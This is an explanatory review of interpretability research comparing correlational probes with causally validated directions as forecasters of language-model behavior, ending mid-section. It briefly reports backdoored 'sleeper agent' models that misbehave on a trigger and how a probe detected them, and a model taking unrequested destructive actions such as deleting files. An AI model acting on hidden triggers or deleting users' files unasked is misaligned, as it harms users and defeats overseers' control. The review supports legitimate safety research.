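# Do causally validated internal measures forecast model behavior better than correlational probes?

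## Probes, causally validated directions and what they are asked to forecast

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Anyone with the model's weights can record the intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, first used these numbers to learn what information a network carries. They now also use them to forecast how a model will behave on inputs nobody has tried, such as whether it will refuse a request, get an answer wrong or act on a hidden trigger.

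To forecast a model's behavior, a researcher needs a quantity inside the model that rises before the behavior occurs. One way to find it is to collect examples with and without the behavior and choose the quantity that best separates them. A stricter method adds an experiment in which the researcher changes the quantity while the model runs, and keeps it as a measure only if the behavior changes too. The experiment takes extra work, and it isn't obvious that it improves the forecast.

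### Activations, directions and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each layer a transformer holds one list of numbers for each token of the text, and that list is the token's activation. In Llama-2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023, it has 4,096 entries. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the field its standard picture of how layers pass these lists along, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum:

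new activation = old activation + attention update + MLP update

Attention carries information from one token's position to another. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that transforms each position separately. The residual stream is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to, so information from an early layer can remain there to the end even if no later layer uses it. Much of the trouble with probes arises because they can detect this unused information.

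An invented model has activations with only two entries. It refuses three requests, with activations (4, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 2), and answers three others, with activations (1, 2), (0, 0) and (−1, −2). A direction is a vector in the space of activations, and the simplest useful one, the difference in means, runs from the average of one class to the average of the other. The refusals average (2, 2) and the answers (0, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 2). We score an activation by projecting it onto the direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. (Strictly, one also divides by the direction's length, which rescales the scores without changing their order.) The refusals score 12, 8 and 4, and the answers score 6, 0 and −6.

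A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so its weights also form a direction. Training searches for the weights that give the smallest error on the labeled examples, while the difference in means is found by subtracting one average from another.

The usual grade for such a measure is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In the invented example, the refusal scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a refusal and an answer (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC grades only the ranking, so a measure with a perfect AUROC can still produce many false alarms if its user sets the threshold too low.

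### Steering, ablation and interchange

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding (2, 2) to the answered request at (0, 0) moves it to (2, 2), the same point as one of the refusals. If the model now refuses, the direction has some influence on refusal.

Ablation removes a direction or a component. The refused request at (4, 2) has a projection of (3, 3) onto the direction, and subtracting it leaves (1, −1), which scores zero. In practice, one subtraction may not be enough because later layers can add the direction back, so *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes it at three points in every layer.

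An interchange intervention replaces part of the activation on one input, the base, with the same part from another input, the source. If the base activation is (1, 2) and the source activation is (4, 2), the intervention replaces the base's component, (1.5, 1.5), with the source's, (3, 3), and the activation becomes (2.5, 3.5). The experimenter knows how the model treats the source, so she can predict what the altered run should produce. The inserted value is also one that the model produces on a real input without intervention.

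All three need controls, because a hard enough push in any direction can disturb a model. Common controls are random directions of matching size or number, and a direction the experimenter has already rejected. A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because the model may have a redundant pathway that can produce the same behavior when the original is gone. This is one reason careful experimenters refit a probe after an ablation to see whether the information survived.

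### The two contenders

A correlational probe is one chosen only for how well it classifies labeled examples. A causally validated direction is one whose steering, ablation or interchange changed behavior as predicted, and by more than the controls did. These definitions don't depend on how the vector was found, so both kinds may come from the same activations and labels. A correlational probe can even become a causally validated direction if it passes an intervention experiment.

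Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared correlational and causal ways of choosing a direction in Llama-2-7B's activations. They gave the model 8,000 prompts that name a person and break off after "was born in 19", recorded the activation at the end of the name, and looked for the birth year in it with three methods. Ordinary least squares picks the direction that best predicts the year, and ridge regression does the same with a penalty on large weights. Distributed alignment search instead tunes a direction so that swapping the component along it between prompts changes the model's output accordingly. For example, putting the component from someone born in the 1980s into a prompt about someone born in the 1920s should move the model's predicted decade toward the 1980s.

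| Method | Squared error in decoding the birth year (standardized) | Squared error in decades after the interchange |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression, penalty chosen by intervention | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The best decoder of the three is useless for intervening on the model, since its error of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. Least squares divides each component's covariance with the target by that component's variance, so a component that hardly varies can receive an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental correlation. The ridge penalty limits such weights by keeping the divisor above a minimum value.

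Testing on held-out data would have revealed the problem here. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. This test does not always help. On a small transformer that had learned to predict a simple random process, the least-squares probe decoded held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe, yet steering with it still had almost no effect. Even the good directions give only partial control, removing about half the error in Llama.

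The candidates for the ridge probe in this experiment, a dozen or so with different penalties, all came from decoding alone, and the intervention only selected among them. If held-out accuracy had selected the same penalty, the same vector would count as a correlational probe, and it would give the same score on every future input. An intervention test can therefore affect only which vector a person picks and how much she trusts it, so any advantage in forecasting has to come from that choice.

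### How the doubt about probes arose

Probing was used to study language before it was used in safety research. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to work from 2015 that extracted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Researchers then trained probes on many networks, and often took high accuracy to mean that a network represented the property, or even that it used the property.

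Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of that accuracy came from the probe itself. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Because these tags reflect nothing about language, a probe can get them right only by memorizing them. On activations from ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, which shows that it could have learned almost any labeling. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse a ranking. ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points higher than its second on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on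 selectivity.

A selective probe may still find information that the network never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a transformer that predicts words from their context, uses a property by removing it from the activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected out the probe's directions, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe beat guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the remaining activations. Removing fine-grained parts of speech reduced its accuracy from 94.1 percent to 12.3 percent, whereas removing an equal number of random directions reduced it to 56.5 percent. A probe could also identify the starts of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing the most common label, but removing that information changed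 word prediction accuracy only from 94.0 percent to 94.2 percent.

That last result comes from runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word masked, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing random directions lowered it by 0.3, so the information may have been slightly useful there. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily a probe reads a property and how much removing that property lowers accuracy, but they had only six properties to compare.

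Belinkov's review points out that researchers train the probe separately from the network, and that the probe's training doesn't take into account what the network does with its activations. But he also reports a 2018 experiment which suggests that one probe had found something the model uses. Giulianelli and colleagues nudged a language model's activations along the probe's gradient, and this improved the model's performance on sentences that test subject-verb agreement.

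Hewitt and Liang scored how well probes predicted tags, Elazar and colleagues measured the damage done by removing a property, and Belinkov reviewed both kinds of work. None of them measured forecasting. These critics showed that a probe can read a property that the model does not use, but they did not test whether such a property predicts behavior poorly.

Later work has strengthened the doubt about whether models use what probes detect, but it has not answered that further question. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whose direction does affect the model's behavior. They split this direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. They then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly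 the model's true-or-false answer responds to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, and ablating 54 such features flipped 27 percent. Ablating 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating 16 random features flipped 1 percent. So a direction can pass an intervention test as a whole even when much of its weight is on features with little effect.

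### Four things people call a forecast

Claims that an internal measure "predicts behavior" cover at least four different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

The most familiar forecasting target is the same behavior on new inputs. For example, a researcher might fit a measure of wrong answers on one set of questions and use it to flag wrong answers on another. Inputs like those used to build the measure are in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them systematically are out-of-distribution. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares causal and non-causal features on this task, using shifts as small as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign.

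A forecast can also concern a later action in the same response. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and the outcome is often still undecided when they begin. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, cut responses off after each sentence, let the model finish each fragment ten times, and counted how often the behavior followed. In one example, a response that opened with "Okay" had a 70 percent chance of complying with a request, compared with 40 percent for one that opened with "Alright". A probe for this task has to estimate this probability from the activation at the end of a sentence. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes predicting what the current run will do from predicting how the model would behave over many fresh runs.

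A more ambitious test is to forecast a different behavior of the same model, one that played no part in building the measure. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models deliberately made to misbehave when a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. The study computed a direction as the difference between the mean activations when the assistant answers yes and when it answers no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Those examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behavior, yet the direction distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that this was because triggered and ordinary activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

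The last kind of forecast is about new models. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training strings equally well, one that counts opening and closing parentheses and one that checks whether they nest properly. A model's answers would show which rule it had learned only on strings where the two rules disagree. Li and colleagues tried to predict the rule from the model's attention on ordinary strings. This kind of forecast ranks whole models. An intervention on one model is evidence about that model, and applying the result to another model requires an extra assumption.

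### Mediators, by-products and traces

All four tasks raise the question of how the measured quantity relates to the behavior. In a stock example from philosophy, air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* credits the example to Jeffrey (1969). Papineau (1978) contrasts the barometer with the condensation of water vapor, which also comes between the pressure drop and the rain. It would not have rained without condensation, but it would have rained even if the barometer had stuck.

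Condensation is a mediator, a quantity through which the cause affects the outcome. In a language model, a mediator is an internal quantity through which the input affects behavior. The ridge direction for birth year is a reasonable candidate, because replacing one person's value along it with another's changes the model's guess.

A measure can predict an outcome without causing it. A barometer helps forecast the weather because its reading and the weather share a cause, though the barometer has no effect on the weather. Li and colleagues found a stranger case in their parenthesis models. Certain attention patterns indicated that a model would follow the nesting rule, but when the researchers ablated the attention heads behind those patterns, they found that some of the heads had been suppressing the rule.

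Many internal measures correlate with a behavior because it is already under way. Kortukov and colleagues trained one set of probes on activations from the whole response and another only on activations from the final answer, where the behavior is already in the text. The answer-trained probes were clearly worse at forecasting the behavior from the reasoning, though the gap narrowed closer to the answer. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that may abstain from acting, a probe for the model's decision had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, close to the 0.63 achievable from the text alone. It reached 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, but by then the activations may simply have reflected what the model had just written.

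AUROC measures only association, so the 0.976 alone does not show which of these relations produced it. The categories can also overlap. A model reads its own reasoning before it answers, so a decision it has already written down is a trace and may also be a mediator of the final answer. A direction that represents this decision could pass an intervention test and still give no warning before the model writes the decision down.

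## When a causal measure should forecast better, and when it should not

People who expect a mediator to forecast better than a probe usually rely on an argument about what stays the same when the inputs change. It has three steps:

1. Training gives a probe whatever separates the labeled examples, and that may be a feature that merely accompanies the behavior in those examples.
2. A mediator affects the behavior through the model's own computation, so its link to the behavior lasts as long as that computation works in the same way.
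3. On new inputs, then, the accompanying feature may lose its link to the behavior while the mediator keeps its own.

Either of the last two steps can fail, and the probe may then turn out to be the better forecaster.

### The invariance argument and its premises

The argument comes from statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, gave it a precise form. They consider a target Y, a list of possible predictors X, and several environments, which are settings that may change the predictors in any way. They assume that for some subset S of the predictors, the same equation holds in every environment:

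Y = g(X_S, noise)

The function g and the distribution of the noise stay the same across environments, and the noise is independent of X_S. The probability of each value of Y given X_S is therefore the same in every environment, so a rule learned in one works in the others. Peters and colleagues prove that in a linear system without hidden causes, the direct causes of Y form such a subset, as long as no environment interferes with Y itself.

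The proof requires the predictors to include every direct cause of the behavior. If one is missing, the relation may change between environments. The complete set of activations at one layer of a trained language model meets this condition, because the weights are the same on every input and the activations therefore always determine the next token's probabilities by the same function. But a causally validated direction supplies only one number per activation, and the rest of the activation contains other causes of the behavior. If those change with the inputs, the link between the direction and the behavior can change even though the weights do not. A redundant pathway is one such omitted cause, and ablation experiments have found redundant pathways in language models. Huang and colleagues, who apply the argument to language models, have to assume that a model that answers unfamiliar questions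 correctly still uses the solution it used on familiar ones.

The third step fails if the accompanying feature also keeps its link. A barometer is an example, because air pressure moves the mercury and brings the storm in the same way everywhere. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the general point that an association produced by a common cause can be highly stable if both links from that cause are natural phenomena that do not vary between settings. A probe that relies on such a feature loses no accuracy when the inputs change.

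Even if all three steps hold, they show only that the mediator's link to behavior survives. That link may be weak, so a probe that has lost some of its accuracy may still forecast better than the mediator.

### A worked example

Suppose a model refuses some requests, and its activations have two coordinates, m and s. The first, m, rises with the harmfulness of the request and is a mediator of refusal, so increasing it makes the model refuse. The second, s, rises when the request mentions weapons. It has no effect on refusal, but most of the refused requests in the labeled examples happen to be about weapons.

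The average of each coordinate is 2 higher for refused requests than for answered ones. Within each class the two coordinates vary independently and follow normal distributions, m with a standard deviation of 1 and s with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear probe then weights each coordinate by its class difference divided by its variance:

weight on m = 2 / 1² = 2

weight on s = 2 / 0.5² = 8

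The probe's score is 2m + 8s. It weights s four times as heavily as m because s is less noisy and the labeled examples contain no evidence against relying on s.

To get the AUROC, we compare the score of a random refusal with that of a random answer. If the class averages differ by D and each class has a standard deviation of σ, the gap between two such scores has a mean of D and a standard deviation of σ√2. Writing d′ for D/σ, the refusal scores higher with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For the probe:

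D = 2 × 2 + 8 × 2 = 20

σ² = 2² × 1² + 8² × 0.5² = 4 + 16 = 20, so σ = 4.47

d′ = 20 / 4.47 = 4.47

AUROC = Φ(4.47 / 1.41) = Φ(3.16) = 0.999

For m alone, D is 2 and σ is 1, so the AUROC is Φ(2/1.41) = Φ(1.41) = 0.921. The probe is clearly better than m on inputs like the labeled ones.

Now let the inputs change while the spread within each class stays the same. The probe's σ is still 4.47, and only D moves.

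| Situation | D for the probe | d′ for the probe | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of m alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the labeled examples | 4 + 16 = 20 | 4.47 | 0.999 | 0.921 |
| s stops being informative | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0.89 | 0.736 | 0.921 |
| s reverses | 4 − 16 = −12 | −2.68 | 0.029 | 0.921 |
| Refusal takes another route, and s still tracks it | 0 + 16 = 16 | 3.58 | 0.994 | 0.5 |

In the second row, refused requests mention weapons no more often than answered ones. The third row might describe a museum's chatbot, where harmless questions are about swords and harmful ones about poisons. The probe then ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order, which is much worse than guessing.

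The last row might come from a company that instructs the model to refuse any request that mentions weapons. Its customers ask only harmless questions, so m is the same on average for refused and answered requests. The instruction causes the refusals through some other part of the model, and the mention of weapons predicts them almost perfectly.

These cases are extreme, and after a milder change the probe often still forecasts better than the mediator. If the class difference on s shrinks from 2 to 1, D is 12 and the probe's AUROC is 0.971, compared with 0.921 for the mediator. The mediator forecasts better only when the difference falls below about 0.62, less than a third of its original size.

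Which measure forecasts better therefore depends on which link the new situation breaks. An intervention test on the old inputs cannot determine this, because in all four rows adding to m produces refusals and adding to s does not. The test does show that m is more than a by-product, which is a good reason to trust it if one expects the accompanying features to change. But it does not rule out the situation in the last row. Adding to m might produce refusals even on the company's inputs, since m can still cause refusal without varying between the requests the model refuses and those it answers. Similarly, oxygen is a cause of every house fire, but measuring the oxygen in houses would hardly help forecast which will burn.

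### What data from old environments can establish

Peters and colleagues developed the argument to find causes, and they reason in reverse, from stable prediction to causation. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests whether each subset of the predictors predicts the target in the same way in all the available environments. It keeps only the predictors that belong to every subset that passed. If there is only one environment, even the empty subset passes, so the method identifies no causes.

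They tested it on measurements of 6,170 genes, treating ordinary observations as one environment and experiments that disabled a gene as another. The method produced eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check against held-out experiments. Six were correct, or 75 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for random guessing. Ranking pairs by correlation gave one or two correct among the top eight. The result depended on a strict requirement that the fitted model describe the data well. With a looser requirement, the method produced 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. This is good evidence that invariance helps to identify causes. But the test concerned how disabling one gene affects another, which is where a causal model ought to do well. It did not compare forecasts in a new environment that nobody had manipulated.

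More environments help, but they cannot settle the matter. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, point out that no amount of data from the old environments can by itself determine which features will stay invariant in a new one. One also has to know something about the causal structure and about what will change. They illustrate this with a disease that has two causes and two symptoms:

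Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise

Each noise term has a variance of 1. In the new environment, the two causes and the first symptom, X₃, shift upward by t, while the second symptom, X₄, keeps its old relation to the disease. The squared errors of rules learned in the old environment are as follows.

| Features used | Squared error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
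| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Using all the variables is best for shifts smaller than about 1.22, and dropping the unstable symptom is best for larger ones. Using the causes alone is never best, because the stable symptom carries information that they lack. In a language model, the counterpart of a stable symptom would be a trace that the behavior leaves whichever route produces it.

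Kostin and colleagues also show how invariant causal prediction can fail here. If the old environments differ only in X₁, the method returns X₁ alone. X₁ is a real cause of the disease, but the other cause also shifts in the new environment, so the error of a rule based only on X₁ grows without limit as t increases. A causally validated direction has the same weakness if it is one of several causes and the others change.

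The effect of the shift in X₃ also depends on how forecasts are scored. The shift adds the same amount, t/3, to every prediction of the rule that uses all four features, which increases the rule's squared error but doesn't change how it ranks cases. A forecaster who only ranks cases would therefore lose nothing by keeping the unstable symptom, but one who raises an alarm above a fixed threshold would get many false alarms.

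A few labeled cases from the new environment can help show which rule predicts better there when the old data cannot. For linear prediction with plentiful old data, Kostin and colleagues prove that choosing reliably between two candidate rules takes a number of new cases roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the rules' errors in the new environment. No method can do this with substantially fewer. Large failures can therefore be detected with few new cases. In the refusal example, if s has reversed, the probe has a 97 percent chance of misranking a single random pair of new cases. Distinguishing an AUROC of 0.736 from one of 0.921 would take a few dozen pairs.

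### Causal predictors on tabular data

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the largest direct test of the argument outside neural networks. It covers 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, a model learns from some groups of people or institutions, then predicts outcomes for a group it has not seen. One task is to predict whether an employed adult in the United States earns at least $56,000 a year, with New England as the unseen region.

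Nastl and Hardt used existing research to classify the features in each dataset. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider set, the "arguably causal" features, added those that plausibly affect the target and those where the influence may run both ways. For income, the causal features were age, sex, race and place of birth, and the wider set included education, occupation and hours worked. In five tasks they also identified anti-causal features, which the target affects, such as enrollment in a government health plan for people with low incomes. They trained boosted trees, neural networks and other models on each set of features, about 42,000 models in total for the main results, and chose among them by accuracy on the familiar groups.

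In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the best accuracy, or tied for it within the error bars, on both the familiar and the unfamiliar groups. This result alone is weak evidence against the invariance argument, because the causal sets were often tiny. They had four of the 23 features for income and five of 7,491 for hospital mortality. In seven tasks, the models trained on the causal sets did little more than predict the most common outcome.

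The drop in accuracy from familiar to unfamiliar groups is a better test, because a model should lose less accuracy if its features keep their link to the target. The causal features had no advantage here either. In seven tasks, models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy than models with only the causal ones. The causal features did better only for hospital mortality, where the model was predicting the most common outcome for everyone. The wider set avoids the problem of size, and its drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of all the features in 15 of the 16 tasks.

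Two further findings count against discarding features because they are not causes. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy on the unfamiliar group. Nastl and Hardt also trained models on 500 random subsets of the features for each task. The only subsets that significantly beat the full set were a few in a task about students' answers to exercises, and these all left out the skill that the exercise tested, which is surely a cause of whether a student gets it right. If the datasets had contained a feature like s in the third row of the refusal example, many of the random subsets without it should have beaten the full set. Most of these datasets therefore seem not to have contained the kind of feature that causal selection is meant to exclude.

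Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the study did not test the theory, because its causal features were not stable. They reexamined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the target changes between groups, for three of the datasets where the full set had the largest advantage. Many of the features whose relation to the target changed most were ones Nastl and Hardt had labeled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, while the relation hardly changed for many non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured causes.

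Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the target depends on one causal feature and several others, and the sign of the others' contribution can flip in the test data. The model trained on all the features predicts better without the flip, but the model trained only on the causal feature predicts better with it. This confirms the arithmetic of the refusal example, but it cannot show which kind of change is common, because they chose which contribution to flip, and the causal model would have failed if they had flipped the sign on the causal feature instead.

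The two sides agree on the theory, but Nastl and Hardt doubt that its assumptions hold in data like theirs. They note that causal effects often vary from place to place; smaller classes, for example, improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. The reply explains why the causal features failed, but someone choosing features in advance would have had the same research to consult and could have made the same choices. So the study is fair evidence of how well causal selection works in practice with such data, but poor evidence of how well it would work if people knew the true causes.

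*CAFE* (2026) reports a more favorable result for a system that uses an estimated causal structure to help construct new features for tabular prediction. When the experimenters changed the inputs in ways that preserved the causal mechanisms, the system's performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based systems. The invariance argument implies this result when the mechanisms stay the same, as they did here by design. The system also kept between 91 and 95 percent of its performance on census data when it moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three moves, one of the correlation-based systems did worse than the raw features. But the *CAFE* system uses causal structure as a loose guide for building features, which is less strict than discarding everything that is not a cause.

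Part of this evidence carries over to language models. A probe trained on whole activations resembles the model with all the features, because it can use the mediator along with everything else. A single causally validated direction resembles a small causal set, so it carries the same risk of discarding stable, useful information. Mislabeled causes should be less of a problem, since researchers can intervene on a direction but can't reassign a person's place of birth. They can also record every activation, so their data need not lack the causes that are missing from a census table, although a measure built on one direction ignores most of them. Huang and colleagues found that causal features forecast better on unfamiliar inputs, so the tabular result is not a general rule. But it does make it unsafe to assume that a direction will forecast well in a new situation because it passed an intervention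 test in an old one.

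## Testing a direction by steering: why good detectors can steer poorly

Several groups have tested steering with directions that detect a property very well, and found that some of them hardly change what the model does. A direction that steers poorly may still forecast behavior well, because steering and forecasting depend on different properties of the direction.

### The steering test step by step

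1. Extract the direction. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common recipe on questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behavior. They recorded the activation at the letter of each answer and averaged the differences. They chose at random which letter stood for the behavior, so that the result would not simply be a direction for the letter A.
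2. Add it at several strengths, including negative ones, which should reduce the behavior. Tan and colleagues multiplied the direction by seven numbers between −1.5 and 1.5.
3. Look for a graded response. For each strength, Tan and colleagues measured the gap between the logits of the two answers (logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities). They then fitted a line and called its slope the steerability. Counting finished answers can hide the gradient. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, steered the small model Gemma 2-2B to stop wrapping its output in code markers. It used the markers on every query at strengths below 2.5 and on none above 3.5.
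4. Compare with directions that should do nothing. In the same experiment, none of 100 random directions removed the markers, and neither did any of ten directions built from irrelevant pairs of words. Anthropic, in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's testing), built control directions from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one in which a train arrives at a station and one in which it leaves.
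5. Hold the side effects fixed. Otherwise a direction can win merely because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. They then compared directions at whatever strengths changed those predictions equally.

If a direction passes the steering test, steering along it is enough to change the behavior, at least in the contexts the experimenter tested. This does not show that the model uses the direction when it runs without steering.

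To forecast behavior, we need to know both the slope from step 3 and how much the score varies across real inputs. Suppose a direction raises the logit gap by 2 for each unit of push, but its score varies by only 0.1 between real inputs. It then accounts for differences of about 0.2 in the gap. A direction with a slope of 0.5 whose score varies by 4 accounts for differences of about 2, ten times as much. The steering test measures the slope but not the variation in the score.

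Anthropic measured both in its work on destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked the model to delete. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before such an action and let an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview continue them. Steering with vectors for calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while steering with vectors for frustration or for a cautious personality made them less likely. In transcripts without steering, the positive-emotion vectors were more active in the steps before a destructive action than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think, and the other vectors were less active. The differences without steering therefore match the effects of steering. But Anthropic reports average differences, and we can't work out from these how often a forecast of a single action would be right.

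Steering results can also mislead because a model may be so undecided that almost any push changes its answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward answering "I don't know" to factual questions, including questions to which a model had been giving varying wrong answers. On those questions, the intended direction raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Without this comparison, an experimenter would have credited the whole increase to the meaning of the intended direction.

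### Why detecting and steering favor different directions

A detector only has to produce a score that separates the classes, and it can do this partly by weighting entries that cancel noise. Suppose entry a of an activation contains a property plus some noise, and entry b contains only the same noise. Then a − b recovers the property perfectly, and the best detector is (1, −1). But steering along (1, −1) moves b just as far as a, although the two classes differ only in a.

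Sadeghi and Becker study a family of directions that runs between these two aims:

direction(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, I is the identity matrix, and Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix of how much each entry varies within a class and how the entries vary together. With λ = 0, the formula corrects fully for noise and gives the linear discriminant, which is the ideal detector if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. As λ grows, the correction weakens and the direction turns toward Δμ. λ acts much like the ridge penalty in Emneby and colleagues' birth-year probes.

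In the refusal example from the previous section, m causes refusal and s only accompanies it, so the steering effect of a push is proportional to how far it moves m. Within each class, m has variance 1 and s has variance 0.25, and the class averages differ by 2 on both.

| λ | Direction (m, s) is proportional to | AUROC on familiar inputs | Change in m from a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 8) | 0.999 | 0.24 |
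| 0.625, the average variance | (1.23, 2.29) | 0.998 | 0.47 |
| Very large | (2, 2) | 0.994 | 0.71 |
| m alone, outside the family | (1, 0) | 0.921 | 1.00 |

The difference in means steers almost three times as strongly as the discriminant and detects nearly as well. The mediator steers best, but it is the worst detector because it uses none of the information in s.

Sadeghi and Becker measured both curves in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little under halfway through each model. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and measured how steering changed the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews and measured how steering changed the odds of positive versus negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". For each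 model and concept, they set the side-effect budget to the amount produced by a small push along the difference in means.

Detection was best when λ was close to the average within-class variance, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.98. The difference in means detected less well, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance. For truthfulness, the direction near the best detector moved the answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference in means did.

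To check that this did not depend on the layer, they repeated the measurements at ten layers for each of three models and two concepts, giving 60 combinations. In 59 of them, the range of directions that steered best lay closer to the difference in means than the range that detected best did, though the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where steering along the difference in means moved the answers slightly the wrong way.

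The evidence that the detector loses some steering strength is firmer than the evidence for how much it loses. In the main experiment on sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between them steered 27 to 56 percent better than the difference in means. But detection used whole reviews, while steering used shortened ones. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the direction near the best detector steered only 22 to 54 percent as strongly as the difference in means, and the advantage of the intermediate direction vanished in two of the three models. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, the direction near the best detector steered 30 percent more strongly than the difference in means when the texts were matched, mainly because the difference in means had become much weaker. The results also cover only directions computed from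 the formula, not probes trained step by step. The measured effects are changes in margins, so even a strong effect may not have changed the model's answer.

For someone choosing a forecasting measure, the AUROCs matter most. Choosing from this family by steering effect lowers accuracy on familiar inputs. It may also yield a direction with less weight on features that merely accompany the property, which could help on unfamiliar inputs. Sadeghi and Becker did not test their truthfulness directions on other truthfulness data, so they measured the loss on familiar inputs but not any gain on unfamiliar ones.

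Sadeghi and Becker did test what happens when a direction is transferred to another model. They fitted a linear map between each pair of models' activations on unrelated text and used it to transfer the directions. The transferred detectors kept 81 to 91 percent of the new model's own above-chance AUROC. The transferred differences in means kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect, a smaller share than the detector kept in 11 of 12 cases. The two percentages measure different things, and nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. Still, the results don't suggest that a direction chosen for its causal effect transfers better between models.

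### Detecting an invented place and declining to describe it

Galeone and colleagues report a more extreme gap. They asked Gemma 2-2B questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and matching questions about real things. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples. Yet the model made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about nonexistent things.

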